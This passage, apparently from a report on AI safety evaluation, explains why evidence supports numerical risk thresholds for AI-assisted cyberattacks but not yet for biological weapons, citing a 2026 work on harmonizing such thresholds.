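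The evidence is also stronger for cyberattacks than for biological weapons. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) calibrates its cyberattack estimates with public incident data and tests on simulated networks. It applies the same structure to biological weapons but finds too little evidence to support a numerical threshold. A team could measure how much feedback helps beginners with a laboratory task, but it would have no sound basis for converting the result into an expected number of deaths.
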